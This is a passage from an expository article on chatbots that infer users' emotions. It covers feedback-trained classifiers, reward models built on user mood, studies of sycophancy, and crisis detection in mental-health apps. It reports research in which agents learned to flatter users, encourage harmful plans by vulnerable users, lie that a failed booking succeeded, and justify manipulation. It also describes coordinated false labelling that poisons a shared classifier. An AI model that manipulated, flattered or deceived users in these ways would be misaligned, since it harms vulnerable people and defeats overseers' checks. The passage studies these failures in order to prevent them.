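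Some people will also submit false corrections on purpose. A false correction that stays in one user's personal classifier harms only that user, but a group could repeatedly label abusive messages as joy until a shared classifier stopped reacting to them. The group could also attach a false label to only one rare phrase, which would be harder to notice. Neither WISE nor Fedorov and Korobchenko's model faced this problem, because their labels came from a dataset and from annotators. A public app can limit how many corrections it uses from each account. If 50 accounts send 100 false corrections each, a cap of five per account reduces the total from 5,000 to 250. The developer should also test every new version on trusted examples that users can't alter, and keep the previous version in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

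Caps and majority votes can treat an unusual but honest user like an attacker. Suppose a falling tone of voice means sadness for 95% of users but is ordinary speech in a dialect that the other 5% speak. A classifier that can't detect the dialect is most accurate on average if it always infers sadness from that tone. It will then consistently misread the dialect's speakers, and their corrections will look like noise.

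Cultures differ in how openly people show emotion and in what politeness requires, so the same restraint can mean contentment in one user and distress in another. Some autistic people have flat or unusual intonation, or facial expressions that a classifier trained mostly on non-autistic people will misread. Autistic people are also more likely to have trouble naming their feelings, so relying on users for corrections puts the most work on people who may find it hardest. Age could matter too. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) sets out a study in which Danish teenagers and adults over 55 use their voices to try to hit a target on a grid of valence and arousal, while a speech emotion model places each attempt. Deliberately produced emotions are an imperfect guide to real ones, but the comparison could show whether the model works better for one age group.

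Personalisation should help these users most, since their $d$ in the formula above is large and a few labels would be enough to beat the average. But the labels have to come from the person, because guessing from their nationality or diagnosis how they express emotion would bring back the problem that Fang and colleagues found with user profiles. Developers also need to report accuracy for each group, because overall accuracy can be 90% when it is 92% for most users and 52% for a group that makes up 5% of them.

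### Stored labels under European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an emotion label linked to an identifiable user is personal data, whether the user supplied it or a classifier inferred it. Users can ask to see the label, have it corrected if it is inaccurate, and in many cases have it erased. If the label reveals something about the user's health, such as depression, stricter rules apply and the developer usually needs explicit consent. Erasing a stored label doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, which is another reason to keep personal adjustments separate from the shared classifier. The EU AI Act adds duties for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This includes classifiers that use the voice or face but not those that read only typed words, although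 the GDPR still applies to labels inferred from text. The Act bans emotion recognition systems from workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes them as high-risk and requires whoever uses them to tell the people concerned.

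## Training replies on users' emotional feedback

A developer can train the agent's replies directly on users' reactions instead of retraining the classifier. But people like replies for many reasons besides feeling understood.

### From reactions to rewards

The standard method has two stages. In the first, the developer trains a reward model on pairs of replies to the same message, where somebody has preferred one reply to the other. The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a message $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, makes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

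$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training raises the score of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model scores a sympathetic reply to the invented message at 1 and a question about the week at 0. These scores imply a 27% chance that the user prefers the question. If the user does prefer it, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Once training swaps the two scores, the penalty falls to 0.31.

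In the second stage, the developer trains the agent to write replies that score well, while limiting how far it drifts from the model it started as. If $\pi$ stands for the agent's probabilities over replies and $\pi_0$ for the starting model's, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every reply the same probability and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Under the best agent for this objective, each reply's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

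For example, suppose the starting model offers sympathy 80% of the time and asks about the week 20% of the time, and the question scores one point higher.

| Cost of drift, $\beta$ | How often the trained agent asks about the week |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

Developers need the drift penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those in its training data. Without the penalty, an agent will find odd replies that score highly by accident. But the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it doesn't measure whether a reply is true or safe.

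### Turning "you misread me" into a preference pair

When users correct the agent, they reject its reading without comparing two replies, so a correction alone isn't a preference pair. For example, the agent might answer the invented message with "I'm sorry this week has got you down." If the user writes "You misread me, I'm just tired", and the agent then asks what kept them so busy, the developer has a rejected reply and a plausible preferred one, and can pair them in two ways.

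One way to train on a correction is to attach both of the agent's replies, from before and after the correction, to the user's original message. If that message said it had been a long week, the agent learns to ask about the week whenever someone writes this. But the agent wrote the better reply only after the user had explained, so the training pair rewards a guess that happened to suit this user. The same guess will be wrong for a user who sends the same message while hiding their sadness.

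The second option is to attach the preference pair to the conversation including the user's correction. The rejected reply would then keep consoling the user, and the preferred reply would drop the subject. This teaches the agent to accept corrections, which is usually what the developer wants. But an agent that learns this too well will also drop the subject when a user denies being in danger.

The developer can also allow for doubt about the correction. In the earlier calculation, the probability that the user was sad was still 0.32 after they said "No, just tired". If the question suits everyone except a sad user, it's the better reply with probability 0.68. Training on that probability stops widening the gap between the scores when the question scores about 0.75 points higher than sympathy, since ln(0.68/0.32) is about 0.75. If the developer treated the preference as certain, training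 would keep pushing the scores apart.

Other kinds of feedback carry less information about the reading.

| Signal | What the developer learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "You misread me" | The reading was wrong, according to the user | Which reply would have been better |
| Choice between two replies | Which one the user prefers | Whether the reading had anything to do with it |
| Thumbs-up | The user liked the reply | What they liked, and what they'd have liked more |
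| Rise in detected mood | The classifier gives a happier reading than before | Whether the user feels better, and whether the reply is the reason |

A thumbs-up rates only one reply, so it doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses comparisons of two replies to the same message. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that the feedback companies get from users for free is generally single ratings rather than comparisons. Other training methods can use single ratings.

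Because a rise in detected mood requires nothing from the user, it is the easiest signal to collect and the easiest to misinterpret. People tend to write to a support agent when they feel worst, so many will feel better an hour later whatever the agent replied. An agent can also raise the detected mood by changing the subject or telling a joke. And a good reply can lower it, for instance when a grieving person stops pretending to be cheerful.

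### Emotion as part of the reward

Rewarding an agent for the user's mood is least risky when the agent also has a task whose success can be checked. *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that help people with tasks such as finding and booking a restaurant. Its main system, EmoLoop, uses emotion at every stage. A classifier infers the user's emotion, a second component chooses what to do and which of five tones to take (neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative), and a third writes the reply.

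The second component learned from a reward with two parts. For the task, it lost 1 point per turn and got 80 points for success or −40 for failure. For emotion, it got 0 points for each turn with a satisfied user, −2 for a neutral one and −4 for a dissatisfied or abusive one. Emotions that the system hadn't caused, such as fear, counted as neutral. Feng and colleagues kept the emotion score at or below zero so that the system couldn't collect points by prolonging a pleasant conversation. Over ten turns, having a constantly dissatisfied user instead of a constantly satisfied one lowers the total by 40 points, while failing at the task instead of succeeding lowers it by 120, so an agent that pleases the user but fails at the task still scores poorly.

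Forty people recruited online tried the systems and reported whether they had achieved their goal and how they felt. They gave 253 valid ratings comparing EmoLoop with a version that ignored emotion, and another 203 comparing EmoLLAMA with its plain version. EmoLLAMA is a single language model that infers the user's emotion and chooses a tone.

| | Reported success | Sentiment rating |
|---|---|---|
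| EmoLoop | 91.7% | 4.15 |
| Same design without emotion | 79.8% | 3.85 |
| EmoLLAMA | 89.4% | 4.16 |
| Same design without emotion | 81.9% | 3.97 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but they don't show what the emotion reward contributed. EmoLoop also differed from its plain version in what it detected and how it wrote, and EmoLLAMA improved without any reward training. Success with simulated users hardly changed (53.1% for EmoLoop and 55.6% without emotion). Perhaps people who enjoyed the conversation were more inclined to report that they'd got what they wanted. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the system "learns how to manipulate human emotional state", though it aims for positive emotions.

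An emotional-support agent often has no task outcome to check, such as a completed booking, so its training reward may depend entirely on the user's feelings. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way, using simulated users instead of people. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, simulates each user from a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, it estimates how that person would feel, updates a mood score from 0 to 100, and writes the next message. A conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the agent's reward is the final mood score divided by 100.

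Training raised the agent's average score on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a mood score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The same training method without that step reached 61.7.

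Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator uses explicit reasoning steps to derive each change in mood from the persona and the conversation. This makes the score easier to inspect, but doesn't show that a person would feel the same. They also cite evidence that the score correlates strongly with established psychological measures of relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned which replies that model scores highly. During training, the agent came to praise users and express deep empathy much more often, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy, but one would expect the same change if praise simply raises a simulated user's score.

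Wang and colleagues' test with guarded users is more relevant to someone who writes "I'm fine". They made a second simulator whose users were more reserved about their feelings and harder to please. The best agent's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with these users. Training on the guarded users instead gave an even lower score with them, 44.7. The researchers suggest that the guarded users gave too little feedback for the agent to learn from.

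Later work changes what the simulator rewards. *MICA* (2026) represents a simulated user's unmet needs for empathy as a point in three dimensions, where the origin means that all the needs have been met. The reward for each reply is the reduction in distance from the origin:

$$R_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

A good reply to a very distressed user might reduce the distance from the origin from 9 to 7, while a careless reply to a contented user might raise it from 2 to 2.5. A reward for closeness to the origin would favour the careless reply, because 2.5 is less than 7. Rewarding the reduction in distance instead gives the good reply 2 points and the careless one −0.5. This removes the advantage of talking to users who were already contented, but the distance still depends on the simulator's estimates.

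*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to scoring every turn by the same criteria, since a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, and practical guidance only later. It proposes changing the reward's priorities as the conversation unfolds. This would help when an agent infers the right emotion but offers the wrong kind of support. However, the system would also have to infer which kind of support the user needs now, and it could get this wrong.

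### What simulated users can show

With simulated users, a developer can run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to a bad reply, and can change one user trait at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with their guarded users. Each simulated user also has an assigned state of mind, so the developer can check whether the agent inferred it correctly, which is impossible with people.

The simulated user's state of mind is still only text and numbers that a language model produced. It resembles the imitated emotions on which Alazraki and colleagues trained their therapy chatbot, and an agent that handles it well may not handle real emotions well. A simulated user doesn't lie awake after a conversation or stop seeing friends because the agent is easier company, and it doesn't return a month later unless the developer simulates that too.

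Simulations are better evidence of danger than of benefit. Simulated feedback only has to resemble that of some real users to show that a training method can go badly wrong, but it has to match how most users feel to show that the method makes people feel better.

### Pleasing without being right

A reply based on a wrong reading can still please the user. Someone who is hiding their distress may be relieved when the agent believes "I'm fine", and a furious person may enjoy hearing that their fury is justified. If such replies get high scores, training will produce more of them.

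Companion chatbots already behave in ways that would earn such scores. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit. The chatbots closely mirrored users' emotions and tended to affirm them, sometimes in exchanges that involved abuse or self-harm. The sample isn't representative, because users chose which conversations to post. The study also doesn't show whether training on user feedback caused the mirroring.

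The best-known case in which user feedback may have contributed to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

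The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

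A small calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. The scores here are invented.

| | Main reward | User ratings | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Flattering reply | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight. The main reward still scores the honest reply higher by the same margin as before, but the ratings now outweigh that difference.

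OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Most automated tests looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users also liked the new version, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

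### Singling out vulnerable users

Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues investigated this with simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. In one setting, therapy-talk, a simulated user tells the agent about a temptation such as drug use, violence or theft, and gives it a good rating if it encourages them to give in. The researchers trained the agent on the ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the agent was encouraging users to give in and advising them on how to do so.

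An agent trained by people who reward bad advice will learn to give it, so Williams and colleagues then made such people rare among the users. Most users now gave sensible ratings, but a minority, whose background described them as gullible or dependent on the agent, still rewarded encouragement of harmful plans. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the agent learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background didn't state outright that the user was gullible.

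The formula for the best agent helps explain this, although Williams and colleagues used a different training method. The formula applies to each message separately, so independent users' ratings don't affect the best reply to a dependent user. If dependent users are a small minority, the agent may learn more slowly, but it eventually learns the same behavior if it can tell the groups apart. An emotion classifier and a long-term memory would make the groups easier to tell apart, since both supply evidence about who is lonely or desperate.

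Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity largely failed to detect the problem. The harmful agents often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues let one agent reason in writing before replying, it usually justified its manipulation by appealing to the user's well-being.

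These results do not show how often such harm occurs in practice. The models are small by today's standards, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice. They argue that the result matters as long as some real users give such feedback, which seems likely. An experiment with real users would be hard to justify ethically.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training an agent to sound warmer may make it less accurate, even when the training doesn't use user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

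| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. An agent trained to be warm may therefore be least reliable when it has correctly recognised that a user is sad.

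Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. For the most important control, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', which suggests that training on the conversations did not itself cause the extra errors.

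Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, added a control that kept ChatGPT's original replies, and trained three small models. Three of their tests, on general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, came from the same question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Averaged over these tests and models, accuracy fell by 5.9 points after warm training and by 6.3 points after training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

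Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three larger models, and among their warm models only the smallest, Llama-8b, lost general knowledge. Small models may deteriorate after almost any extra training of this kind, while larger ones may be more sensitive to the style. Testing the original replies on large models would help settle the question.

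Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that uniform warmth can make models less honest. They built a smaller dataset that matched the tests better, and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts once warmly throughout and once in a tone that suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Most accuracy losses shrank. But on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of all three models were less honest than the adaptive ones.

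| Honesty under pressure | Original model | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Shi and colleagues also put factual questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, but didn't find that this consistently hurt the warm models' performance more than the originals'. Emotional messages made most models worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes raised a false alarm, responding to a medical question with crisis resources instead of the answer the user needed.

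Their preliminary experiment with an empathy reward is the most relevant to this kind of training. The reward made the model more empathetic but reduced its factual recall and honesty, and slightly increased its sycophancy. The experiment used one model and a single training run, so it needs repeating.

Studies also disagree about safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output. They reduced the problem by rewriting the training conversations so that the users are disagreeable and the agent responds warmly and calms them down. This may help because ordinary training conversations teach an agent that being warm means going along with the user.

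### Rewarding more than satisfaction

The most direct remedy is to reward the accuracy of the agent's emotional inferences separately from user satisfaction. A developer could have the agent record its inference before replying, compare it with what the user later reports, and count the user's satisfaction only when the inference matches the report. Adding the accuracy and satisfaction scores would instead let high satisfaction make up for a wrong inference. But an agent rewarded whenever users confirm its inferences will learn to suggest labels that people readily accept, such as "a bit overwhelmed". Checking inferences against the emotional states assigned to simulated users avoids this problem but relies on the simulator.

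Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they didn't test the idea. EmoLoop partly tests it by combining task and emotion scores, in a setting where success is easy to define. Shi and colleagues' adaptive tone is another partial test, though it used example replies instead of rewards. The adaptive tone made Llama less sycophantic, but Llama still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time.

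Training on delayed outcomes would help with replies that feel good now and do harm later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But long-term satisfaction is hard to connect to any one reply. People who were harmed may have left before anyone asks them, and those who remain may be satisfied because they have come to depend on the agent. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much beyond what one or two steps produced. They expect better long-term training methods to make manipulation more effective.

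Expert judgements can catch what users overlook. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem even though the ratings looked good, and the company has since committed to letting such concerns block a release. Experts can't read every conversation, so Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In another setting, the agent had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The filter stopped this lie, but the agent then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

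The last option is to cap the weight of user signals. Any cap below 37.5% would keep the honest reply ahead of the flattering one in the invented scores. Williams and colleagues came close to testing a cap when they mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. The therapy-talk agent remained harmful, but its benchmark scores improved, which made it look safer than it was. The safety data probably contained few messages like those of the vulnerable users, so user ratings still determined the replies to them. A cap has to hold for each kind of message, especially messages from people in distress.

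*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting points when a reply mirrors the user's emotion too closely:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\right)$$

Here $E$ converts a text into a numerical representation of its sentiment, and sim measures how similar the message and the reply are. With the suggested values, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, which are theoretical, a reply with a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.05 points and one below 0.3 loses none. The penalty might discourage an agent from matching a user's anger, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent read the user's emotion correctly. It could penalize suitable sympathy for an openly sad person and miss mistaken sympathy for someone who wrote "I'm fine", because in the second case the message and the reply differ in tone.

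## Asking users to confirm a detected crisis

Some people who write "I'm fine" are thinking about suicide. Many mental-health chatbots run a separate detector for signs of danger, and several ask the user to confirm what it has found before acting. This is another correction loop, but a user who wrongly answers "no" can lose the help they need.

### From detection to escalation

Suppose the user in the invented exchange adds, "I honestly can't face another one." A chatbot that asks before acting would take four steps.

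1. Detection. The detector flags the message as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts.
2. Question. The chatbot asks, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?"
3. Answer. The user says yes or no, or ignores the question.
4. Escalation. After a "yes", the chatbot offers a helpline or a safety plan, or alerts a person. After a "no", it may simply go back to the conversation.

The simplest detectors look for keywords. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (Lo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes CARES-MDD, a chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong, whose trigger terms include "suicidal", "death" and "giving up". A message about giving up smoking could trigger it, and "I can't face another one" contains none of those three terms. A trained classifier can consider the whole sentence. Developers can also leave detection to a general language model by describing the task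 in its prompt, as Kang and Hong (2025) did in *Development and Evaluation of a Mental Health Chatbot Using ChatGPT 4.0*. They warn that the model's responses vary even with the same prompt, so it can't be guaranteed to always behave as intended.

Chatbots also differ in what they do after detecting a possible crisis. CARES-MDD immediately suspends its usual replies and displays crisis hotlines. W-MA-02, a version of the chatbot Woebot, first asks users whether they are in crisis. In the study reported in *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*, it gave those who said yes a list of emergency numbers, followed by exercises for upsetting thoughts. Staff didn't monitor the detections or the answers, so nobody would have noticed if a user in crisis said no.

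*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* describes a planned trial in which, when an adolescent confirms a detected crisis, the chatbot tells them that it will notify the hospital's care team, then alerts clinicians who are on call day and night. This is much better than giving the adolescent a list of phone numbers, but the alert still depends on the adolescent confirming the crisis.

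### Why the two errors have unequal costs

Missing a crisis can result in a death, while a false alarm usually takes a minute of the user's time and irritates them a little. Asking the user to confirm a detected crisis can cause the more serious error, because the user can deny it and lead the chatbot to drop a correct detection. The earlier rule for when to ask would still justify the question, even when the agent has very little doubt, because a missed crisis is so serious.

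The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the chatbot escalates. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a chatbot has no strong reason to ask first. Telephoning the user's parents is far more intrusive, so asking first is more useful. Some escalations are harmful even when the detection is right. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, includes a chatbot called Clare R that refers users to crisis services and then blocks them from using the app. Another 2026 review, *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, cites Collins and colleagues, who documented safety features that harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. A user who has lost a conversation that way has a good reason to deny being in crisis the next time a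 chatbot asks.

### Tessa and the phrase "hurting myself"

Tessa was a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. It led users through eight conversations on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, exercise and bingeing. Researchers wrote most of its replies in advance. X2AI, the company whose platform it ran on, supplied a crisis module that reacted to keywords.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers looked for faults in the chatbot Tessa. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. From December, seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts every month and picked out replies that seemed wrong, which took them no more than 60 hours in total. They had no fixed criteria, so each reader relied on their own judgement.

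In one exercise, Tessa asked a user to recall a conversation in which someone talked negatively about bodies, and to suggest a better way to respond. The user wrote that they would let their mind move on and recognise that "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". This was a good answer, but the words "hurting myself" triggered the crisis module, and Tessa asked whether the user had recently thought about taking their life.

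The user said no. Tessa replied that this was good to hear, then asked whether they wanted to stop talking. The user said no again, and the exchange looped for ten more lines. The user then wrote "I broke the bot", left, and did not return.

Tessa accepted the user's denial, so the confirmation question worked. The failure came afterwards, when the program apparently had no working way to return to the exercise, so correcting the agent did not help the user.

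The crisis module fired nine times during the study. Chan and colleagues don't report how many of those nine users were in danger, or how many other users in danger the module missed. Their examples suggest it could miss many. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance, that their family didn't like them and that they had no friends. Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight "and could see my bones". Tessa congratulated her on remembering a moment of confidence.

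The team replaced most of the stock praise with neutral statements, and chose between replies using software that classified each comment as positive, negative or unsure. It also disabled reactions to phrases unrelated to the program, such as "change the subject", which a user had suggested as a way to deal with negative talk but Tessa had processed as a command. The team kept the crisis module because it might identify a real crisis, and accepted that it would sometimes raise false alarms.

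Keeping the crisis detector was sensible, because nine interruptions among 2,409 people are acceptable if even one was justified. But a developer can keep a detector and also fix what happens after a user says they are not in crisis. Chan and colleagues list conversation loops among the bugs they dealt with, but they don't say whether answering "no" now returned the user to the exercise.

From 10 March 2020, after many of the changes, the researchers reviewed another 26,305 comments and found only minor errors. They admit they had no data showing that the changes improved users' experience or that users thought them necessary, but they defend the changes as plainly reasonable and likely to keep frustrated people from leaving. Some of the changes only made the replies less embarrassing. When Tessa asked for a small goal for healthy eating, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told them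 to pat themselves on the back. The new version thanks the user for thinking about the question, which avoids praising starvation but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, still doesn't address it.

### What Wysa's 82% measures

Wysa, the mental-health app that proposed a grounding exercise to a social worker's abused client, asks users to confirm a crisis before it escalates. According to a trial record in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, it checks that it has understood a worrying message correctly, then starts its "SOS pathway", which offers helplines, a safety plan and grounding exercises. Users can also start the pathway themselves with an SOS button that stays on the screen.

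Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* reports that 1,038 of 19,950 users (5.2%) had a crisis instance within a year. In 82% of these instances, the AI detected a possible crisis and the user confirmed thoughts of self-harm or suicide. In the other 18%, the user chose the SOS pathway without being asked. The press release, Wysa's *AI Detects 82% of Mental Health App Users in Crisis* (2024), presents the 82% as a detection rate for all users in crisis.

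That claim would need the detector's sensitivity, the share of real crises that it catches:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{crises detected}}{\text{crises detected} + \text{crises missed}}$$

Wysa's 82% is a different fraction:

$$\frac{\text{detected and confirmed}}{\text{detected and confirmed} + \text{started by the user}}$$

It excludes people whose crisis the AI didn't detect and who didn't press the button, as well as people whose crisis the AI detected but who said no.

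Suppose Wysa recorded 1,000 crises, 820 that the AI detected and users confirmed, and 180 in which users pressed the button without having been flagged. Suppose also that 400 more people in crisis were not flagged and didn't press the button, and that another 200 denied a correct detection. The AI would then have detected 1,020 of 1,600 crises, or 64%, and led 820 people, or 51%, to help. Wysa's figure would still be 82%, because it counts only recorded crises. If the company made the button harder to find and only 90 people pressed it, the figure would even rise to 90%.

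The instances that users confirmed and those they started themselves add up to 100%, so the total must exclude detections that users denied. Neither Wysa's summary of the study nor its press release gives the number of denied detections. Without it, readers cannot work out how often the AI raised a false alarm, or how many users who denied a crisis might have been hiding one.

The study does show that an app can ask many people to confirm a crisis and that many will say yes. After confirming, only 2.4% chose to call a helpline, although the app repeatedly encouraged them to, which suggests that offering a phone number may not be enough. About 49% used the safety plan and 47% used the grounding exercises. Wysa doesn't show that these prevented any harm. It reports that 400 users credit the app with saving their lives, but it has no comparison group.

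If the people who tried Tessa had crises at the same rate as Wysa's users, about 125 of them would have had one within a year, but Tessa's module fired only nine times. The comparison is rough, because people come to Wysa for help with their mental health, while Tessa's total includes anyone who sent at least one message. Even so, the module very likely missed some crises.

A company can estimate how many crises it misses by searching for them independently of its detector. *Beyond Simulations* did this for Ash, another mental-health chatbot. The study sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and used a language model to judge each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but the app's own classifier had not. The study counted a case as a failure only if neither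 the classifier nor the chatbot's reply had given the user crisis resources.

This is a much better basis for a claim about missed signals than Wysa's, but it still can't count a crisis that the judge also missed or that the user never put into words. Conversations from September 2025 went to the psychologists if they received at least one flag out of four, while those from December needed three. The later batch could therefore show fewer failures simply because the researchers examined fewer doubtful cases.

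### What confirmation does to the numbers

An invented example shows why a confirmation question can look so successful. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 involve a crisis. The detector flags 90 of these, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 harmless conversations. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, so its precision is about 15%.

The chatbot now asks all 585 users whether they are in danger and drops the matter if they say no. Suppose that 98% of the users flagged by mistake say no, and so do 30% of those in a real crisis.

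| | Detector alone | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 90 | 63 |
| Crises missed | 10 | 37 |
| False alarms | 495 | About 10 |
| Precision | 15% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 63% |

Asking users to confirm improves precision. Almost all the false alarms have gone, and most of the people who now reach the helpline page need it. But the number of missed crises, which precision doesn't measure, has almost quadrupled. The detector had correctly flagged all 27 of the additional people missed.

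Precision doesn't reveal this loss, because it hardly depends on how many people in danger say no.

| Share of people in crisis who say no | Crises missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 89% |
| 30% | 37 | 86% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of missed crises nearly triples while precision falls by seven points. If an app records only confirmed crises, its developers can't tell which row applies to it.

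Accepting every "no" avoids 485 false alarms but dismisses 27 real crises, or about 18 false alarms for each crisis. That trade makes sense only if missing a crisis is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If escalation means showing a phone number, missing a crisis is far more than 18 times as bad. If it means sending the police to somebody's home, the harms are closer, so asking first is easier to justify.

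In the same figures, 27 of the 512 people who deny being in danger are in danger, or about 5%. That is well below the 15% for everyone the detector flagged, so a denial is evidence of safety. But the rate is 1% across all conversations and about 0.1% in those the detector never flagged. A person who was flagged and said no is still roughly fifty times as likely to be in crisis as someone who was never flagged, so treating the two alike discards most of the information the detector provides.

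The 30% is a guess, and the detector may be better than many real ones, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on either. As long as some people in danger say no and the chatbot always believes them, asking users to confirm must increase the number of missed crises.

### Denial of suicidal thoughts

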